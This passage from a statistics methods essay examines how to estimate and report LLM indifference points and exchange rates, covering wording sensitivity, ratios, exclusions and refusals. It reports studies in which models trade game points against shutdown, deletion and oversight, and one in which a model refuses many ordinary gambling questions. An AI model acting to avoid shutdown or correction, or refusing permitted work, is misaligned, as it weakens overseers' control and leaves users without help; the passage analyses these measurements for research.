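In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attributed about half of the variance in correctness to prompt changes for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The contrast with Messing's 2.7% is smaller than it looks, because Romanou and colleagues count every question whose answer changes between right and wrong, while Messing measures the effect on the average score, in which such changes can cancel out. Romanou and colleagues also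 ran each prompt only once, so their share includes sampling noise, and they describe it as an upper bound.

Their changes also included typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. Paraphrases lowered accuracy much less in most models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 percentage points over six benchmarks, compared with 6.49 points for the worst change to individual words. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, was an exception, dropping 5.66 points for the worst paraphrase and 9.32 for the worst word change. A careful researcher's list of wordings won't contain typos, so the paraphrase results are more relevant to an indifference point.

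Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated sampling noise, which comes from repeated answers to the same question, from question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In comparisons between pairs of models, sampling noise was usually larger, but the balance depended on the settings. On a coding benchmark, sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, although the total was similar. The study did not measure the effect of wording separately, so its results can't show whether sampling matters more than wording.

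The sizes of these effects on accuracy don't predict the sizes of the effects on thresholds. Suppose a rewording raises the log-odds of an answer by 0.5. The share of responses giving that answer rises from 50% to 62% if the model was indifferent, but only from 95% to 97% if it already strongly favored the answer, as it might on an easy test question. On the graded set's curve, the same change moves the threshold by 0.5 / 2.4 = 0.21, or a factor of 1.6. A model's accuracy on a knowledge test can therefore barely change with wording even when its indifference point depends heavily on it.

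Survey answers about values are a closer comparison. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models, using 30 prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over prompts to the standard deviation over repeated draws and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise exceeded the typical difference between models.

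Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise. Some of the prompts also differ in meaning, since a "world citizen" might hold different views from an "average" person. Even so, the results show that repeated draws can badly underestimate uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers did not vary over repeated draws, which the researchers ran at deterministic settings, but its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of 29 alternative prompts.

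Their ratio is easy to apply to the token gambles. In the main study by Mikaelson and colleagues, the indifference points of the nine models choosing for themselves had a standard deviation of about 0.35 tokens, much of it due to Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 5's indifference point had a standard deviation of about 0.34 tokens across wordings. A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how cautious Opus 5 is compared with the other models, even with 50 draws at every amount.

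### Whether newer models need fewer wordings

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 could mean that wording is becoming a minor problem. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and found that their indifference points generally became more stable with each generation. If that trend held for all dilemmas, a study of a new model could test two or three wordings and use its draws for a finer ladder.

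The evidence for that trend doesn't cover rewording, however, because the fifteen models were tested only with changes to the answer format, option order, presentation and prompted reasoning. Only the four current models were tested with the structural and semantic variants, so the experiment can't show that older models were more sensitive to wording. More capable models also aren't always steadier. In the survey experiment, noise exceeded the differences between models on six of ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

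The trend also coincides with a move towards expected value. The indifference point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is nearly risk neutral on this ladder. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make expected value easier to calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models may be stable because they do the same calculation however the question is phrased. A model that relies on this calculation would lack that source of stability in a dilemma with no expected value to calculate.

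Whether a model applies one fixed rule to a task seems to predict how stable its answers are when the wording changes better than whether the task has a computable answer. The models' answers hardly moved in the bridge scenario, which no calculation settles, but Opus 5's answers moved in the token gamble, even though it has an obvious calculation. A researcher has to test several wordings to find out whether a model is applying a fixed rule.

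The confidence dilemma is more like the scenarios with shifts of 0.15 to 0.24 than like the token gamble, because nothing in the prompt lets a model calculate how many dollars of a stranger's money a promise is worth. Its usual ladder covers four powers of ten, so shifts of that size would be 0.6 to 0.96 on the log scale, or factors of about 4 to 9 between the lowest and highest thresholds. Until someone measures the effect directly, it's safer to start with about ten wordings, even for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model switches between the same two levels in all ten wordings, the next step is to add levels between those two.

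Rewording also covers only part of the variation in how a model is used. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that an alternative wording significantly changed 10% of preference comparisons, while a different deployment context changed 37%. These percentages depend on sample size as well as effect size, but other measures in the study also showed a larger effect from context. Ten paraphrases of one prompt can therefore give a good estimate of the average indifference point in one context but miss a larger change between contexts.

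## From an interval to a reported exchange rate

A threshold in dollars is already an exchange rate between a good and money. To compare two goods that have no price, a researcher can measure each against money and divide. Suppose a model reveals an ordinary secret when a stranger would otherwise lose $1,000, but reveals a patient's diagnosis only when the loss reaches $4,000. A paper might then report that a diagnosis is worth four secrets, but this ratio is less certain than either threshold.

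### The ratio of two thresholds

A ratio becomes a difference on the log scale, and the variances of independent estimates add. If both thresholds have the graded set's standard error of 0.204, then

log10(ratio) = log10(4,000) − log10(1,000) = 0.602

SE = √(0.204² + 0.204²) = 0.289.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.04 to 1.17, so the ratio is 4 with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 14.7. To estimate the ratio as precisely as a single threshold, the researcher needs twice as many draws for each good.

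The ratio's uncertainty can't be read directly from the two separate intervals, $400 to $2,500 and $1,600 to $10,000. The interval for the ratio excludes 1 even though these two overlap, so their overlap doesn't mean that the goods might be worth the same. Dividing their most extreme limits gives 0.6 to 25, which is too wide because the two estimates would rarely both be that far off in opposite directions.

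When the separate intervals are asymmetric, the researcher can combine them one limit at a time. The ratio's lower limit depends on how far the first threshold might be below its estimate and how far the second might be above its own. The researcher measures both distances on the log scale, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the distance from the estimated log ratio down to its lower limit. The upper limit uses the opposite pair. The earlier model with a threshold of $97,000 had a profile interval of $36,000 to $1.1 million. Its ratio to the graded set's $1,000 is 97, with an interval of about 24 to 1,300. The delta method would give 23 to 420 and miss most of the uncertainty above the estimate.

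None of these intervals tests whether the ratio is an exchange rate between secrets. A ratio of 4 means that the diagnosis outweighs a loss four times as large as the loss an ordinary secret outweighs. We can infer that the model would give up four ordinary secrets to protect one diagnosis only if a $4,000 loss matters to it four times as much as a $1,000 loss, and four secrets matter four times as much as one. A dilemma that sets several secrets directly against one diagnosis would test whether the model makes that trade.

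Measuring both goods under the same wordings can make the ratio much more precise. In this invented example, each threshold comes from 200 draws per level:

| Wording | Ordinary secret | Diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 | $1,600 | 5.0 |
| 2 | $630 | $2,000 | 3.2 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 4.0 |
| 4 | $1,260 | $6,300 | 5.0 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $12,600 | 3.2 |

The thresholds vary by a factor of about ten between wordings, but the ratio stays between 3 and 5. A t interval based on the five log ratios runs from 3.0 to 5.3. If the researcher ignored the pairing and compared the two columns as separate samples, the interval would run from 1.1 to 15.

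Pairing removes only the wording effects that both goods share. Sampling noise remains, so with ten draws per level the same design would typically give an interval of about 1.7 to 9.

For step curves, the width of the gaps limits how precisely the ratio can be estimated. If the model switches between $1,000 and $10,000 for the secret and between $10,000 and $100,000 for the diagnosis, the ratio could be anything from 1 to 100. The midpoints give exactly 10, but that figure reflects the ladder's tenfold spacing. If both switches are in the same tenfold gap, the ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 10, so the data don't show which good the model values more. Four rounds of bisection for each good would narrow the ratio to within a factor of about 1.15 either way.

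### Thresholds outside the ladder

Suppose that a model breaks the confidence 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3 times in ten draws at each of the five rungs of the usual ladder. The share never reaches one half, but software will still extend the fitted curve until it does, at about $260,000. The profile interval runs from about $65,000 to almost $1 billion. The upper limit depends entirely on the curve keeping its logistic shape across four powers of ten where there are no draws.

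A lower bound is much better supported. The profile likelihood puts it at about $65,000. A weaker bound assumes only that the probability of "break" rises with the amount. One "break" in ten draws at $10,000 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 39% for that probability, which is below 50%, so the threshold is above $10,000. Three in ten at $100,000 give a limit of 61%, which is above 50%, so they don't show that the threshold is above $100,000. The researcher should report the bound and the assumption it needs.

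Bounds on two thresholds can also bound their ratio. If one threshold is above $65,000 and the other is at most $2,500, the ratio is at least 26. If both thresholds are above the ladder, the experiment gives no information about their ratio.

Summaries across models should also include thresholds that are known only as bounds. Suppose three models have thresholds of $500, $1,000 and $4,000, and two that never crossed are reported as "above $100,000". The median is $4,000, however far above $100,000 the last two thresholds are. Leaving those two models out and taking the geometric mean of the rest gives $1,260, which makes the group seem much more likely to reveal the secret than it is.

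This problem arises often in *Beyond Mimicry*, which studies how models trade game points against consequences such as shutdown. The study used 50 draws at each intensity from 0 to 10. Only 15 of its 48 combinations had a switching point in range, although the results table lists 16. The table gives a slope, a p-value and a switching point for each fitted curve, but no interval for the switching point.

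Some switching points are far outside the scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 68.83 for human oversight and −51.07 for free time. For oversight, the slope is 0.03 with a p-value of 0.45. Whenever the p-value from this kind of test is above 0.05, Fieller's set for the threshold is unbounded, so 68.83 carries no information. Extrapolating beyond the scale is invalid even when the slope is significant. GPT-5's switching point for shutdown is 12.32, on a scale where 10 stands for the longest shutdown imaginable. Since 12.32 has no meaning on that scale, "no switch up to 10" would be the accurate entry.

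The switching points inside the range differ in precision. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and capability restrictions, the estimate is 5.15 with a slope of 0.72 per point, and the planning rule implies an interval of about ±0.33. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deletion, the estimate of 4.50 is the midpoint of a gap between 4 and 5, and the model could switch anywhere in that gap.

Claude Opus 4.1's switching point for deletion, 0.50, is also the midpoint of a gap between tested intensities, but the lower intensity, 0, meant no possibility of deletion. The model took the points when there was no risk and declined them at the smallest risk tested. It might accept a risk half that size, or it might refuse any risk at all, in which case no exchange rate between points and deletion exists. Only tests with much smaller risks could distinguish these possibilities.

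### Exclusions and refusals

Researchers often remove data that don't give a sensible threshold. If the removed cases differ from the rest, the remaining results are biased, and an interval computed from them doesn't account for that bias.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson and colleagues exclude a combination of model and scenario if the choice curve reverses direction, if the estimated threshold is at an end of the ladder, or if the model makes an obviously bad choice at either end, such as taking a sure payment that is no better than the gamble's worst outcome. These rules are reasonable because a single crossing would describe none of these cases well. But a threshold at the end of the ladder may reflect an extreme preference, and removing such cases pulls the average towards the middle.

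Only 6 of the 21 scenarios passed the checks for Qwen3-8B, and on those its average attitude to risk was indistinguishable from neutral. Every other model was somewhat risk averse. But in plain dollar gambles with the widest spread of payoffs, Qwen took the sure amount at every level of the ladder, including the lowest. This could be extreme caution or a failure to do the task, and its answers aren't enough to tell which. Either way, "neutral" is a poor description of the model as a whole.

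The strictness of a monotonicity rule also affects which curves a researcher keeps. *Beyond Mimicry* classifies a curve as monotonic only if the share of answers never moves in the wrong direction, even by one answer in 50. If a model's true curve were exactly the logistic fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about capability restrictions, sampling noise alone would break that rule in roughly two experiments out of three. A step curve would almost never break it, because answers at its unanimous levels don't vary. The study uses the rule only to label curves, but a researcher who discarded every non-monotonic curve would remove mostly gradual ones and conclude that models switch abruptly. The later risk study avoids this by ignoring reversals that are small or within sampling error.

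When the number of exclusions is known, a reader can work out the worst case. Mikaelson and colleagues compared seven older models with their successors on 21 scenarios each, which gave 147 model-scenario combinations per generation. The checks removed 16 combinations for the older models and 6 for the newer ones. In the remaining combinations, the scenario's story shifted the threshold in 65 of 131 for the older models (50%) and 43 of 141 for the newer ones (30%). If the threshold had shifted in none of the older models' excluded combinations and all of the newer models', the shares would be 44% and 33%. The newer models' share would still be lower, so exclusions can't explain the finding that they are less sensitive to context.

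They also list the comparisons that failed the checks and mark them in the charts, so readers can decide how much weight to give them. One of these, for Qwen, had the largest raw shift in the token experiment, about 4.1 tokens.

An exclusion in *Utility Engineering* is harder to assess. The paper tested models' patience by offering them $1,000 now or between 0.5 and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months, and fitted a logistic curve to find the indifference point for each delay. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. The finding that larger models discount the future in a more human-like way therefore applies only to models with consistent curves.

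Refusals cause a similar bias within a single curve. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about gambling with its own tokens when the tokens had no further use. It refused 69% of the matching questions about a human's tokens, 70% of calls in the scenarios about AI systems, and 33% in those about human affairs. It refused up to a third of calls even for plain gambles with no story.

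The damage depends on the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses a share r of draws at every level and breaks the confidence in a share p of the rest. If it had always answered, its overall share of "break" answers could have been anywhere from

(1 − r) × p to (1 − r) × p + r.

The threshold could then be at any level where this range includes one half. With the graded set's slope, an r of 10% adds uncertainty of a factor of about 1.24 in either direction, on top of the sampling error. With r at one third, the factor is 2.9. Once half the draws are refusals, the remaining answers put no limit on the threshold.

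These limits hold regardless of why the model refused. In some dilemmas the researcher can narrow them by counting a refusal as the choice it amounts to in practice. In the confidence dilemma, a model that declines to discuss the secret has kept it, so counting refusals as "keep" is defensible. No similar argument works for a choice between two gambles. The refusal rate at each level belongs in the report however refusals are counted, especially if it changes with the stakes.

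### Exchange rates from a fitted utility model

*Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and calculated exchange rates from the answers in three stages.

The first stage turns choices into utilities. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

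P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The second stage fits a curve to the mean utilities for each good, utility = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. The third finds the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. If both goods have the same a, then

quantity of X / quantity of Y = exp( (b for Y − b for X) / a ).

By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The paper gives no interval with that figure.

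Suppose, with invented numbers, that a in the formula is 0.5 and the two values of b differ by 1.15, which gives a rate of 10. If the difference has a standard error of 0.2, the log of the rate has a standard error of 0.4, and the 95% interval is about 4.6 to 22. If a were 0.25 instead, the same difference and standard error would give a rate of 100 and an interval of about 21 to 480. A small a means that the model's utilities hardly depend on the number of lives, so an extreme exchange rate can come from a model that is nearly indifferent to quantity and only slightly favours one country. Uncertainty in a would widen these intervals further, just as an uncertain slope widens the interval for a threshold.

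A close fit between the log curve and the utilities doesn't remove this problem. The paper drops a good from the analysis if the mean squared error of its curve exceeds 0.05, so a good just within that limit has a typical error of about 0.22. If *a* is 0.5, an error of that size in *b* would change the rate by a factor of 1.6.

The chart for human lives uses Japan as the reference good and expresses every country's rate relative to it, so an error in Japan's curve moves all the other rates by the same factor. If ten countries all seem to be worth less than Japan, those ten findings are therefore not independent. Comparisons between two of the other countries avoid this problem because Japan's error cancels.

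A bootstrap could give an interval for the whole calculation. The researcher would resample pairs of outcomes, keeping all the answers to a pair together, and repeat all three stages for each replicate. *Utility Engineering* chose later pairs adaptively, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities, so a faithful simulation would have to repeat that selection. The interval would reflect sampling noise and the effect of which pairs were compared, but it would still depend on the assumption that choosing between two options reveals what the model values.

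### When a neutral answer changes the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, with every pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

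They conclude that the question format produced the apparent ranking, and that forced choices can make a model look biased when it would treat people equally if given the option. *Utility Engineering* partly answers this. Its averaging over both option orders already allowed for ties, and GPT-4o's utilities still came out unequal. The paper also notes that a model may deny favouring any nationality if asked outright. On that view, "No preference" is a learned denial, and the forced choice reveals a leaning that could affect decisions with no neutral option.

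The two studies also measured different things. Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings, and they did not compute exchange rates. A ladder with a neutral option would make the results easier to compare. The researcher could set one life in Japan against 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 in the United States. A model that values all lives equally should be neutral at 1 and choose the larger number from 2 upwards. A model that trades at ten to one should choose the Japanese life until the other number is close to 10. If the model chooses the neutral option every time, it is not comparing the lives at all, and the ten-to-one rate describes only its forced choices.

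With three possible answers, the choice curve has two thresholds, one where the model stops choosing the first option and one where it starts choosing the second. The model is indifferent in the range between them. Forcing a choice reduces that range to a single point, whose position may depend on something as slight as which country is most prominent in the training data.

A confidence interval does not cover this kind of error, because every repetition of the experiment would use the same answer format. More draws make both the forced-choice ranking and the neutral result more precise. The 11 countries form 55 pairs, and all 330 answers on the five-point scale were neutral. If these answers are treated as independent draws, the confidence interval for the rate of any other answer lies below 1%. The two formats can therefore have narrow intervals around contradictory results.

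It is more informative to report the results for both formats, and say which format resembles the decisions being studied, than to treat format as another source of random variation, like wording. Rewordings are meant to keep the question the same, whereas adding a neutral option changes which answers the model can give. Averaging the two results would give a mild ranking that GPT-4o showed in neither format.

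### Prices from a ratio of coefficients

Economists often estimate willingness to pay from choices between products that differ in several features at once. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied this method to models acting as travel assistants. Each of 240 dilemmas offered two hotel rooms that could differ in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. A logit model gave each feature a coefficient, and the price of a feature is

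willingness to pay = − (coefficient of the feature) / (coefficient of price),

with both coefficients in their original units. This is a ratio of two estimates, like a threshold, and the delta and Fieller methods work in the same way.

The tables report the prices without intervals. GPT-4o would pay HK$116 extra for a harbour view when the rooms were in one order and HK$365 when they were reversed. In the first order, the coefficient for the view was not significant even at the 10% level, so a 95% interval around HK$116 would extend at least HK$138 either way and include zero. Some of the difference between the orders may be noise, but readers can't tell how much from the published prices.

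Reusens and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0 and asked each dilemma once in each order. As with Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models, the standard errors therefore reflect how well the utility formula fits, not variation in repeated answers. They tested other sources of variation separately, using three paraphrases, a second set of dilemmas, and ten runs at temperature 0.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exchange rates were the most stable and Llama 3.3 70B's were the least stable.

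A feature's description had a larger effect than many of these changes. Llama's price for club access was HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and HK$864 when it mentioned only the club. A longer description of the harbour view almost doubled Gemini's price for it and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices. As with the neutral option, an interval calculated from one description wouldn't account for how much the price changes with another.

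Some of the estimated prices are outside the range of the experiment. Rooms cost from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no dilemma had a price difference above HK$1,600. Llama's estimate of HK$1,874 for club access relies partly on assuming that the values of separate features add up. When the prompt described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimate for club access was HK$92,562, because price had almost no effect on its choices and the denominator was therefore close to zero. "More than HK$1,600" would be a fairer summary.

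At the opposite extreme, Gemini always chose the cheaper room when the user was a student on a tight budget. The data were perfectly separated, and Reusens and colleagues fitted no model. The choices still give a bound, because prices differed in steps of HK$400. Whenever a better room cost HK$400 more, its extra features were worth less than that to Gemini.

Reusens and colleagues also excluded four smaller models because of strong position bias, poor fits, or a positive price coefficient, which would mean that the model preferred to pay more. They discuss these failures openly and at length, but their conclusion that larger models have interpretable prices is still partly a result of this selection. If a model's true response to price is close to zero, chance will make some fitted coefficients positive and others slightly negative. Dropping only the positive ones leaves very high prices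 that look meaningful.

### What a report should state

A reader needs to know how the researcher obtained an exchange rate before deciding how far to rely on it. For the two running examples, the essential information fits in a short table:

| Item | Graded set | Step set |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | $10 to $100,000 in tenfold steps | $10 to $100,000 in tenfold steps |
| Draws | 10 per level | 10 per level |
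| Wordings | 1 | 1 |
| Indifference point | $1,000 | between $1,000 and $10,000 |
| 95% interval | $380 to $2,600 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Interval method | profile likelihood, logistic curve in log dollars | profile likelihood, logistic curve in log dollars |
| Variation included | finite number of draws | finite number of draws and position within the gap |
| Variation left out | wording, scenario, answer format | wording, scenario, answer format |
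| Refusals and exclusions | none | none |

A real report would add the model version, the temperature, the balance of option orders and the exact prompt, including whether it allowed a neutral answer. If the study used several wordings, the report should list the threshold for each and say whether the main interval is for the average over those wordings or for a wider population of them. If it gives a ratio, it should say whether both goods were tested with the same wordings.

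Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design before collecting data, as many social scientists do. For an indifference point, it is most useful to fix the answer format, the exclusion rules and the treatment of refusals in advance, because choosing any of these after seeing the answers can change the result. Publishing the number of each answer and of refusals at every level, separately for each wording and option order, lets readers refit the curve and check the interval.
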